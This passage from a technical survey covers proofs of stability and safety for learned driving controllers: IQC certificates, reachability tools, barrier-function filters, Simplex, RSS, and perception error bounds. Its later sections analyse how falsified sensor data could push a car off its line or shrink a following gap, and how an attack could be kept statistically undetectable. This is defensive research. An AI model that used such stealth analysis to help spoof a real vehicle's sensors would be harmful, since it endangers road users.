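where the sum runs from the start to any later step. The term under the sum enters the Lyapunov condition in the same way as the Sᵢ. Other IQCs describe delays, limits on the steering angle and some nonlinear parts of the plant. In an inverted pendulum, for instance, Yin and colleagues replace sin θ by θ minus a remainder. They treat the remainder as an unknown block with a slope between 0 and 0.25, which is correct for angles up to 0.73 radians.

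An IQC can also describe the neurons more precisely than a sector bound does. A sector bound allows a neuron's output to jump from the upper edge of the sector to the lower edge from one step to the next even if its input has hardly changed, which is impossible with a fixed tanh curve. The "off-by-one" IQC uses the limits on the curve's slope to link each neuron's behaviour at successive steps.

### A car at 28 metres per second

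The vehicle example uses the four lane-keeping states introduced earlier. The car weighs 1,670 kilograms and travels at 28 metres per second, about 100 kilometres per hour. Yin and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the controller to raise a numerical reward. The network issued 50 commands per second. The road's curvature changed at random between steps, but the road never bent more sharply than a curve with a 200-metre radius.

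The stability analysis assumes a straight road. It accounts for the steering limit of 30 degrees each way and an unknown linear actuator error with norm at most 0.1. An error of this size can make the steering up to 10 percent too strong or too weak, or shift its phase by up to about 6 degrees. The bound does not cover a delay of even one 20-millisecond step, which shifts the phase by 180 degrees at the highest frequency. The example also has no IQC for delay, although steering lag can reach the 200 milliseconds mentioned earlier. The analysis therefore does not cover attacks that delay steering commands.

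With first-layer inputs limited to r = 0.6, the solver found a certificate both with and without the off-by-one IQC.

| Description of the neurons | Trace of P | Determinant of P⁻¹ | Largest r with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors only | 4.4 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 0.67 |
| Sectors and off-by-one IQC | 2.9 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | 1.4 |

The region is an ellipsoid, so its volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, although Yin and colleagues call it proportional to the determinant itself. The off-by-one IQC therefore enlarged the region by about 85 percent, which is less than the increase in the determinant.

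No eigenvalue of P can exceed its trace, 2.9, so the ellipsoid contains every state with norm up to 1/√2.9 = 0.59, measured in metres, radians and seconds. If the car is 0.59 metres off its line, with no heading error or sideways motion, the proof guarantees that it returns. A car that starts on the line but points 0.05 radians to the side moves sideways at 1.4 metres per second, which puts its state outside this bound, though it may still lie inside the ellipsoid.

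In other directions, the ellipsoid extends beyond the range where the vehicle model is reliable. The product of the largest offset, sideways speed, heading error and turning rate in it must be at least √(1.1 × 10⁶), or about 1,050. If the first three were 5 metres, 10 metres per second and 1 radian, the largest turning rate would be at least 21 radians per second, more than three full turns a second. The model assumes that tyre forces are proportional to slip, which is true of real tyres only at small slip angles, so the ellipsoid has little meaning for a real car except near the path.

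The certificate also applies to only one speed, because the matrix A depends on speed. A constant bend moves the loop's resting point away from zero, which the theorem with unknown blocks does not allow, and changing curvature is a disturbance that the analysis leaves out. The certificate therefore covers only a straight road, although the network was trained on bends. Stability does not imply safety, so the certificate alone does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane.

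### Training with a certified margin

A check on a finished network may fail and leave the engineer with no certificate, so Junnarkar and colleagues run the check during training. Their controller combines a linear system with memory and activation functions without biases. In each round, the algorithm takes a reinforcement learning step, then solves a semidefinite program to search for a Lyapunov function that certifies the required disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. If one is found, training continues with the new controller. Otherwise, the algorithm projects the controller, changing its parameters as little as possible to reach a controller with a certificate.

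This projection is hard to compute directly because the stability condition multiplies the unknown controller parameters by the unknown Lyapunov matrix, which makes the problem nonconvex. Junnarkar and colleagues hold one set of weights fixed and change variables so that the condition becomes linear in the new unknowns. They first project the controller in these variables to obtain a valid Lyapunov matrix. They then return to the original parameters and search the controllers that this matrix certifies for the one closest to the trained controller.

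Unlike the car's certificate, this method can use the wide sector [0, 1]. That sector includes neurons whose output is always zero, so the controller's linear path around its neurons must stabilize the plant by itself. The neurons can then raise the reward. In return for this requirement, the certificate holds for every starting state of the linear model, not just those in an ellipsoid.

The test simulated a flexible rod on a cart, not a vehicle. The controller pushed the cart and measured only the position of the rod's tip. Junnarkar and colleagues required a disk margin of 0.353, which allows the gain to fall by 30 percent or rise by 43 percent (about 3 decibels), or the phase to shift by 20 degrees. This is less than the rule of thumb mentioned earlier, a gain factor of 2 and a phase shift of 30 degrees. The reward, out of a possible 4,000, averaged about 3,000 over three training runs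 for networks without a margin requirement, 2,250 for the certified network and 1,500 for a linear controller with the same certified margin, also over three runs each. The certified network's reward was about a quarter lower than that of the networks without the requirement, and this reduction was half as large as the linear controller's.

Junnarkar and colleagues certify the margin on a two-state model with a rigid rod, but measure rewards on a four-state model in which the rod bends. With the usual stiffness of steel, the bending rod resonates at about 39 Hz, and near that frequency its tip responds about 30 times as strongly as the rigid model. The disk covers factors only up to 1.43. The controllers worked on the flexible rod in simulation, but the certificate covers neither that rod nor the simulation's 20-newton limit on force.

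### Reachability analysis

Unlike a Lyapunov proof, which covers all future time, reachability analysis covers a limited time, often a few seconds. It computes a set that contains every state the loop can reach from a given set of starting states. If this set contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe for that period. The method handles nonlinear plants directly and needs no Lyapunov function.

The program first computes a set containing every command the network could issue from the current set of states. It then computes a set containing every state the plant could reach one control period later under those commands. Each computed set is somewhat too large, and the excess can grow from step to step. In the one-neuron example, a state between −1 and 1 gives a command between −1.14 and 1.14. If the program treats the state and the command as unrelated, it computes a range of −2.14 to 2.14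 for the next state, although the true next state is always within 0.21 of zero. Good tools therefore track how the command depends on the state.

A yearly "friendly competition" compares such tools on the same hardware. In 2025 its problem set had 12 benchmarks and five tools took part, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. These are some of the results for one tool, CORA, which represents sets by polynomials:

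| Benchmark | Plant states | Hidden layers of the network | CORA's result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Verified | 3.1 s |
| Simplified car driving to a goal | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | Verified | 8.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | Verified | 30.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | Undecided | 100.1 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | Verified | 423.5 s |
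| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | Verified | 2.0 s |

The cruise control problem is the closest to ordinary driving. The car ahead is travelling at about 32 metres per second and the following car at about 30 when the car ahead suddenly starts to brake. For the next five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the follower would cover in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. CORA proved this for all the starting states. But the gap starts at 79 metres or more, when only about 52 is required, and the leader's braking command is only 2 metres per second squared, while an emergency stop can be several times as hard. The proof also assumes that the network receives the exact gap and speeds.

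The tools can also prove that a controller is faulty. For an airplane model with 12 states, CORA took 2.7 seconds to find a run that leaves the safe set and confirm it with a set-based calculation. Such a result is definite, whereas "undecided" may reflect a weakness of the method.

Small changes to the model can matter as much as the choice of tool. One participant, immrax, modeled the controllers as acting continuously, while the others modeled each command as held until the next sample. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute disagreements on two benchmarks to this difference. The same issue arises in a car, where an attacker or an overloaded computer can change the interval between commands.

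The 2026 competition had four tools and kept the same 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026), so the largest plants still had 12 states. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, 2025) describes a separate, larger event with eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. This competition tests statements about a network by itself, such as limits on its output for a given range of inputs. Such a result can be one step in a proof about a car, but it does not include the car's motion or the feedback.

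### Checking neural Lyapunov functions

The certificates of Yin and colleagues use a quadratic V, which makes the search convex but restricts the region to an ellipsoid. A neural network can serve as V instead and fit the true region of attraction more closely. Proving that it is a valid Lyapunov function then means checking that

F(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)) > 0

throughout the region, except at the target itself, where g(x) is the state that follows x in the closed loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to do this with a program that computes guaranteed bounds on functions built from standard operations.

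The program starts with a box, which gives a range for each state variable. It replaces every nonlinear operation in F with two straight lines, one below it and one above. For example, ReLU, a common activation function, outputs max(0, v). If v can range from l < 0 to h > 0, the upper line joins the two end points of the curve, and the lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1. The program combines these lines, working backwards from the output to the state, into one linear function that is never above F on the box. This function's smallest value on the box is at a corner and is easy to compute. If that value is positive, the program has proved the condition for the whole box.

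If the program cannot prove the condition over a whole box, it cuts the box in two and tries again, because its straight-line bounds fit a curve better over a short range. This procedure, called branch and bound, can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Meanwhile, the program searches for states that violate the condition. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no verdict.

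F is zero at the target, so no strict bound can hold in a box around it. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance, and in one example they check that V(g(x)) − 0.9V(x) is less than 10⁻⁶. Over many steps, this bound proves that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, but not that it reaches zero. For a car, the difference may be too small to matter, depending on how V is scaled.

The corners of a box can contain states from which V does not fall. Li and colleagues warn that even a valid certificate would probably not pass a check that required V to fall in the entire box. The program therefore checks only that, at each state, either V falls or V(x) is above some level ρ.

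The tutorial also argues that older approaches, including semidefinite programs, typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. Two of its contributors, Zhong and Zhang, also develop a competition tool based on the same program, so the comparison is not neutral. The program's flexibility is less open to dispute, because it accepts networks of many designs and can check stability or safety with small changes to the code.

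### Conservatism

When a search for a certificate fails, the loop may still be stable. In the one-neuron example, the sector bound allows a next state of up to 0.5, more than twice the true maximum of 0.21. In the vehicle example, sectors alone give no certificate beyond r = 0.67, but the off-by-one IQC, which changes only how the neurons are described, certifies the same network in the same car up to r = 1.4.

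Reachability tools have the same weakness. In the docking benchmark, simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed set grows too large to be useful. In a benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after each of the four starting ranges was shrunk to 40 percent of its length, which left less than 3 percent of the starting set's original volume.

The time a proof takes can depend more on how a controller was trained than on its size. The two navigation networks in the table have the same number of neurons, but CORA took about 210 times as long on the one with standard training as on the one trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. An engineer who knows that a proof will be required can therefore make it much easier by training for it, though the rewards Junnarkar and colleagues report suggest that a certificate may somewhat reduce performance.

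### Network size and number of states

The off-by-one IQC adds one state to the analysis for each neuron. For the car, with 4 states and 64 neurons, the Lyapunov matrix grows from 4 by 4 to at least 68 by 68, and the number of independent entries grows from 10 to at least 2,346. A network with 10,000 neurons would need about 50 million entries. Even without this IQC, the matrix in the stability condition has at least one row for every neuron.

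Branch and bound is more sensitive to the number of plant states. Cutting each state's range into 20 pieces gives 160,000 boxes for four states and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve. A good program avoids most of these cuts by splitting only where its bounds are too loose, but it cannot always avoid this growth. Verifying a network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Sasaki and colleagues wrote in 2026 that very large networks, like those used in many real applications, remained a challenge.

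Whether a stability proof is feasible for a driving system depends largely on which part contains the learned controller. A small network that tracks a planned path using a handful of measured states is about the size of the benchmarks, and an engineer could realistically try to certify it. An end-to-end network receives camera images with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, which makes it impractical to divide its input range into small regions. Faster bounds would help analyze the network, but the proof would still lack a model of the images.

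### The assumption of a known state

Yin and colleagues assume a controller u = π(x) that receives the true state, but they note that the analysis is much the same for u = π(Cx), where C is a known matrix that selects or combines states. Junnarkar and colleagues' controller also receives a known linear output, the position of the rod's tip. A perception network would fit this assumption if it reported offset and heading without error, but a real one adds an error that depends on the image, and the theorems contain no term for that error.

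A constant false measurement leaves this certificate intact, just as it left the stability margins unchanged. If an attacker adds 0.5 metres to the measured offset of a car that starts on its line, the falsified offset obeys the equations that Yin and colleagues certified, because the tyres respond the same way wherever the car is in the lane. The falsified offset also starts within the 0.59 metres that the trace guarantees, so the proof applies to it. It therefore settles at zero, which leaves the real car half a metre to the side of its line.

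## Safety proofs when the controller relies on learned perception

Unlike the stability proofs above, safety proofs can include a term for perception error. They assume a maximum error, and the controller keeps the car that much further from danger, so the guarantee depends on whether the assumed maximum is correct.

### Forward invariance and control barrier functions

A safe set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. Control engineers describe the set by a function h of the state x that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the theory to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that a set with a smooth boundary is forward invariant exactly when h does not decrease at any point on the boundary.

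Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, where it may be too late to act. A control barrier function extends it to the whole set. The function h qualifies if, at every state, the car has some command u for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh with a positive constant k. The car may then approach the boundary, but h cannot shrink faster than e^(−kt), so it never becomes negative. If a disturbance pushes the car out of the set, the same inequality forces h to rise and brings the car back. A Lyapunov function could also keep a car in a set, but it would confine the car to ever smaller regions around one point, which is stricter than safety requires.

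For a plant of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate ḣ is ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), which is linear in u. A safety filter can therefore take the command u_d that a neural network proposes and solve a small optimisation problem in every control cycle:

minimise ½‖u − u_d‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

If u_d satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter issues the nearest command that satisfies it. The proof does not depend on the network's weights or size, so it avoids the scaling problems of the stability proofs.

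*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the method to adaptive cruise control with h = s − τv, where s is the gap, v the car's speed and τ a time gap. It sets τ to 1.8 seconds, following the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. Keeping this gap is a hard constraint, while reaching the driver's chosen speed is a soft one that the controller relaxes when the two conflict.

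A time gap of 1 second makes the arithmetic easier and requires 20 metres at 20 metres per second. Let u be the car's acceleration, vₗ the speed of the car ahead and k = 0.5 per second. In metres and seconds, the inequality becomes

u ≤ vₗ − v + 0.5(s − v).

If both cars travel at 20 metres per second with a gap of 24 metres, the filter allows an acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared. It would reduce a request for 3 to 2 and leave a request for 1 unchanged. At a gap of 20 metres, it allows no acceleration.

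The inequality can also require more braking than the car can provide. If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and a stationary car is 30 metres ahead, the filter requires braking at 15 metres per second squared, roughly twice what tyres can usually provide. Braking at 8 metres per second squared would stop the car in 25 metres, so the collision is avoidable, but the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. The engineer therefore has to choose an h that takes the braking limit into account. The choice of h also matters for steering. Steering does not change the sideways offset directly, so an h based on offset alone would give an inequality without the steering command in it.

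### Simplex

The Simplex architecture replaces the whole controller when necessary, rather than correcting individual commands as a safety filter does. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one drives. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) discusses this architecture for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In its version, the monitor returns control to the learned controller once the vehicle is safe and stable again.

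The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. If the safe controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch at least 35.3 metres before an obstacle. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) replaces such a fixed distance with an onboard reachability calculation. The monitor switches if the set of positions the car could reach overlaps an obstacle or the reachable set of another vehicle.

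The monitor can only check for obstacles that perception reports. If the network misses a parked lorry, the monitor finds no obstacle in the reachable set and lets the learned controller keep driving. *Perception Simplex* (2022) adds a verifiable obstacle detector as a backup for the network, and notes that earlier safeguards for control and planning did not directly address missed obstacles. Running a second copy of the network would not help much, because both copies have the same faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours different algorithms or sensors, and lets the learned and verifiable perception components cooperate. The same reasoning applies to attacks on the scene, since an object that fools one copy of a network will fool the other.

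### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent every collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) therefore proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the duty to drive with reasonable care. Its rules define what a car must do to avoid causing a collision, under stated assumptions about how badly others may drive.

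The rule for following assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than B. The follower needs a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate by at most a, and then brakes at b or harder until it stops. With follower speed v and leader speed vₗ, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − vₗ²/(2B),

or zero if this expression is negative. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the next is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

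Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If the follower instead brakes as hard as the leader, responds in 1 second and does not accelerate before braking, the braking distances cancel and the formula gives 20 metres, as in the filter example. The safe gap depends heavily on the parameters, and the 2017 paper leaves their values to discussions with regulators.

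When the gap becomes unsafe, the follower must brake within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. The paper proves that no collisions occur if every road user obeys all the RSS rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X to check the proof for one vehicle following another in the same lane. KeYmaera X is a program that verifies proofs about systems combining continuous motion with discrete decisions.

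These proofs use the true gap and speeds, and the 2017 paper assumes that hardware and software work without error. If the leader is travelling at 15 metres per second but its perceived speed is 20, the formula above, with B = 8, makes the required gap 10.9 metres too short. A small relative error can also be dangerous. In the paper's example, a stopped vehicle is 150 metres ahead, and a position error of 5 metres, or 3.3 percent of the distance, places it at the roadside instead of in the car's own lane.

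The paper handles sensing errors by testing on recorded drives. It aims for a fatal accident probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. To test for this with only about 10⁵ hours of recordings, it relies on at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. If each missed an object with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, both would miss it with a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, but an attacker can make both subsystems fail at the same time.

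### Adding the perception error bound

A safety filter can allow for a bounded perception error by assuming its worst value. Suppose the measured gap differs from the true gap by at most ε, while the speeds are correct. The true gap is then at least the measured gap minus ε, so the filter uses that lower value in its inequality. With ε = 0.5 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, it enforces a measured gap of at least 20.5 metres, which keeps the true gap from falling below the required 20 metres.

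An error in the relative speed has a larger effect. If the reported relative speed can be wrong by 0.5 metres per second, the filter in the example has to add another 0.5/k = 1 metre. Otherwise, the car could end up as much as 1 metre short of the required gap. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that, under disturbances, the filter keeps the car in a slightly larger set than the intended one.

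Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend the method to errors in any part of the state. With the estimated state x̂ in place of x, the filter requires

∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ bound how quickly ∇h·f, α(h) and ∇h·g change with the state. The term with ‖u‖ makes the inequality harder to satisfy for large commands, because the filter may be wrong about their effect. In the following example, the gap appears only in α(h), so an error in the gap alone gives L₁ = L₃ = 0 and L₂ = k. The inequality again adds exactly ε to the required gap. The optimisation problem remains convex, so a computer can solve it quickly.

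Suppose an attacker makes the sensors overstate the gap by 8 metres. An unmodified filter accepts a real gap of 12 metres because the sensors report 20. The filter with the 0.5-metre allowance accepts a real gap of 12.5 metres. If the attack continues while the car ahead brakes to a stop, the second filter guarantees only that the real gap in metres is at least v − 7.5, so the cars can touch while the follower is still travelling at 7.5 metres per second. The filter's inequality holds for the reported values throughout.

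The engineer could cover this attack by setting ε to 8 metres and enforcing a gap of 28 metres. But an attacker who controls the sensor can overstate the gap by more than 8 metres, and a large ε can leave the filter with no acceptable command. To guarantee safety, engineers therefore need a reason to believe that the true error stays below a practical ε. They have three main ways to obtain such a bound.

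| Source of the bound | Premise | How an attacker violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Error near the training data | The image is like those recorded from nearby states | Alters the image while the car is in a familiar state |
| Certified robustness | The change to the input stays within a stated size | Makes a larger change |
| Conformal prediction | The new error is exchangeable with recorded errors | Chooses the error deliberately |

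### Error measured near the training data

A perception network is usually most accurate where it has many training examples. Dean and colleagues express this by a bound on the error at a state x:

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lr + σ/√n,

where n is the number of training states within a distance r of x. The constant L describes how much the correct answer can vary over that distance, and σ describes the noise in the training labels. Four times as many nearby examples halve the noise term.

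The barrier function determines the largest error the filter can tolerate at each state. An engineer can combine that limit with the bound to calculate how many training images the safety proof requires at that state.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A perception model trained on 800 images estimated its position and tilt from a virtual camera. The Segway left its safe set with an ordinary safety filter, but stayed inside from the same starting state with the measurement-robust filter and an assumed error bound of ε = 0.2. The largest estimation error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly above that bound, so the theorem did not strictly cover the run. Dean and colleagues also estimated the constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ from a grid of sampled states, which can miss a steeper change between grid points. The result is evidence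 that allowing for measurement error helps, but not a verified guarantee, and driving on a road produces far more varied images than this simulation.

An attacker can violate the premise without moving the car into an unfamiliar state. Because n counts training states, and a car in the middle of its lane has many of them nearby, the formula predicts a small error even if someone has painted a false line on the road. The proof also assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state. An attacker can break this assumption by falsifying the image from a car at the edge of its lane to match the image from the centre.

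### Certified robustness

A certificate of robustness proves that a network's output stays the same, or within a stated range, for every change to its input up to a certain size. Randomized smoothing produces such certificates for large networks. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and takes the most common answer. A small deliberate change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

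In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues connect this technique to steering. Their network classifies the weather or road surface from a camera image. The controller converts the class into a range of cornering stiffness (the sideways force a tyre produces per unit of slip angle) and uses the range to choose its settings and the highest safe speed. Mistaking rain for snow only makes the car drive too slowly, but mistaking snow for sunshine may make it lose its grip. Yang and colleagues therefore certify only that the predicted class stays in a set of safe classes.

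Let p be the share of noisy copies that give the most common class, q the share that give the most common unsafe class, and ν the standard deviation of the noise. The certified radius is

(ν/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With ν = 0.25, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the radius is 0.58. It limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values.

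Yang and colleagues tested the system on images from the CARLA simulator and two sets of real road images. They calculated the stability of the resulting control loop but did not drive a car. Their measure of instability is zero when the loop is stable, and it was zero for all three datasets before the attack.

| Dataset | Instability under attack, ordinary classifier | Instability under attack, best smoothed classifier |
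|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 200 | 6.4 |
| RTK, real roads | 37.5 | 19.0 |
| RobotCar, real roads | 61.5 | 6.8 |

Smoothing helped on every dataset, but some attacks still destabilised the loop. The paper gives the attack size as 255 without a unit, so the remaining instability may come from attacks outside the certified radius. A second version of the system estimated the cornering stiffness directly and gave the controller a certified interval. It kept instability at zero on all three datasets, and its speed was close to that of the same kind of system before the attack.

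Yang and colleagues stress that the interval method works for a perturbation of any size. But the engineer has to choose the size in advance, and a larger size widens the interval and slows the car, which may even have to stop. They report certified radii for classification between 0.55 and 2.26. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as is usual with this technique, turning two black pixels white is a change of √6 ≈ 2.45, which exceeds the largest radius. A sticker on a road sign changes many more pixels, and an attacker who replaces the camera signal can change all of them.

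Certified robustness can therefore rule out attacks that make faint changes across an image, but few physical attacks on a scene change the image so little. A certificate for an image also covers only the perception step. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies the technique to another step, predicting how other road users will move.

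### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to bound a network's next error, without assumptions about how the network works. The engineer runs the trained network on calibration images whose true answers are known and ranks the errors by size. If the next error is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every order of the errors is equally likely, it is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. With 999 recorded errors, the next error therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest.

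For driving, an error bound that holds for a single image with 99 percent probability is weak. A network that processes 20 images a second handles 1,200 in a minute, so the bound would fail an average of 12 times a minute. The engineer can instead calibrate on whole drives, using the largest error from each. With 99 recorded drives, the largest error in any of them bounds every error in the next drive with a probability of at least 99 percent, provided that the drives are exchangeable. Raising that probability to 99.999 percent would require at least 99,999 drives.

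The probability is also an average over all conditions. A network's error could stay within the bound on almost every daytime drive and exceed it on most foggy nights, if foggy nights are rare in the recordings. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the bound vary with the system's state, which can help if the errors differ from state to state. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) combines conformal prediction with a barrier function to choose among planned driving trajectories.

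Feedback can break exchangeability even without an attacker. A new controller steers the car into different positions, where the camera takes different images, so errors recorded with the old controller may no longer be representative. The offline validation of RSS has the same weakness because it uses recordings of human drivers. The 2017 paper describes the effect of any reasonable driving policy on the images as minor and proposes augmenting the data to compensate.

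An attacker violates exchangeability because the recorded errors arose by chance, while the attacker chooses an error and a moment that will do harm. If the largest recorded error was 0.5 metres, the bound would not cover an attack that overstates the gap by 8 metres, however much more attack-free driving the engineer recorded. Adding known attacks to the calibration data would not restore exchangeability either, because the attacker can choose a different attack after the engineer has fixed the bound.

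### Monitoring the premises

Defenders of conditional guarantees can reply that a proof is useful even if an attacker can break its premise, because it identifies what the car has to monitor. In the following example, the proof reduces a general worry about the perception network to whether the reported gap is within 0.5 metres of the true one. *Slow Down, Move Over* partly puts this into practice by deriving monitors from its formal model of RSS and using them to measure whether cars in a simulation behave as the model assumes.

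Some of the three premises are easier to monitor than others. A car can compare a new image with its training images and slow down if the image is unusual, although an attacker may be able to construct an image that passes this test. The car cannot measure how far an attacker has changed an image, because it never receives the original. It also cannot establish exchangeability from a single drive, and it cannot count violations of the bound because it does not know the true gap.

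A second sensor offers a more direct check. If the camera and the radar each measure the gap to within 0.5 metres, their readings can differ by at most 1 metre. A larger difference proves that at least one bound is false. If the attacker falsifies only the camera, an overstatement of 8 metres produces a difference of at least 7.5 metres and triggers the alarm. An overstatement of up to 1.5 metres may go undetected, so a filter that uses the camera reading should enforce 21.5 metres instead of 20.5 at 20 metres per second. The check fails if the attacker falsifies both sensors in the same way.

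The reply is therefore convincing when the car has an independent measurement for comparison and a safe action to take after an alarm. It is less convincing when the only evidence about the error comes from the sensor under attack. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that filters designed for bounded or random errors cannot handle deceptive attacks. Their method instead enforces the safety condition for every state that would fit the measurements if at most a given number of sensors were giving false readings.

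## Theorems on falsified sensor data: what can be detected and what can be corrected

A car can respond properly to a false measurement only if it detects the falsification or can work out its true state from other measurements. Theorems set limits on both, which depend mainly on how many sensors the attacker controls. An attacker who controls every sensor that reveals the car's position in its lane can, under certain conditions, move the car out of the lane with little risk of an alarm. If the attacker controls only a few of those sensors and the car has enough others, the car can still work out its true position.

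### Anomaly detection as a hypothesis test

Most anomaly detectors for control loops compare each measurement with a prediction. A Kalman filter predicts the next reading from a model of the plant and earlier noisy measurements, and the detector checks the residual, the difference between the predicted and actual readings. A χ² (chi-squared) detector raises an alarm when the squared residual is too large for the usual noise. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector adds up the excess over many steps, so it can also catch a small error that persists.

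The detector is a statistical test between two hypotheses. In normal driving, the data come from a known distribution P. During an attack, they come from another distribution, Q, which the attacker chooses and the engineer does not know. Lowering the detector's threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. A device that ignores the data and sounds at random 5 percent of the time has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a true-alarm rate (the probability of an alarm during an attack) of 5 percent. A detector is therefore useful only to the extent that its true-alarm rate exceeds its false-alarm rate.

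These rates apply to each decision, so a detector that makes 100 decisions a second with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent raises five false alarms a second on average. That is far too many for a car that has to brake or pull over at every alarm. Alarms also tend to come in runs, so *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) models the probability of an alarm as depending on whether the previous step had one.

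Control theorists have studied four classical kinds of stealthy attack:

- A replay attack feeds the controller a recording of earlier, normal measurements.
- A covert attack changes the commands and removes the effect of the change from the measurements.
- A zero-dynamics attack uses commands whose effect on the plant does not appear in the measurements.
- A false data injection attack adds errors to the measurements, usually errors that fit the plant model.

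*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out that researchers usually define stealthy attacks relative to one type of detector. An attack that escapes a χ² detector may still trigger a different one, so an attack may count as stealthy only because the engineer chose the wrong detector.

### Stealth against every possible detector

Under Khazraei and colleagues' detector-independent definition, an attack is ε-stealthy if, at every moment after it starts, no possible detector has a true-alarm rate more than ε above its false-alarm rate. With ε = 0, no detector can do better than random guessing.

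Nobody can test every possible detector, but the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the best one. It compares how likely the data are under P and under Q. The gap between its two alarm rates equals the total variation distance between P and Q, which is half the area between their density curves. Khazraei and colleagues bound this distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over Q of the logarithm of q/p, where q and p are the two densities. The distance is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)), so an attack is ε-stealthy if

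KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε²)).

For ε = 0.1, the right side is about 0.01 nats (the unit of divergence under the natural logarithm). An attack within this limit keeps every detector's true-alarm rate within 0.1 of its false-alarm rate. For example, a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would catch the attack at most 15 percent of the time.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose an attacker shifts one measurement whose noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A shift of m gives a divergence of m²/(2σ²), so the limit of 0.01 nats allows a shift of up to 0.14σ. But an exact calculation shows that even a shift of 0.25σ keeps the best detector's advantage within 0.1.

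The divergences of independent measurements add up, so evidence of an attack accumulates over time. If every measurement is shifted by 0.05σ, the total divergence exceeds 0.01 nats at the ninth measurement. An attack that remains ε-stealthy indefinitely can therefore leave only a limited amount of evidence in total. Khazraei and colleagues contrast their definition with an earlier one that let the divergence grow in proportion to time, so an attack could satisfy the earlier definition and still eventually trigger an alarm.

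The constant 0.9-metre error in the earlier lane example would fail this test, because the measured offset jumps by 0.9 metres when the attack begins, which is faster than any car can move sideways.

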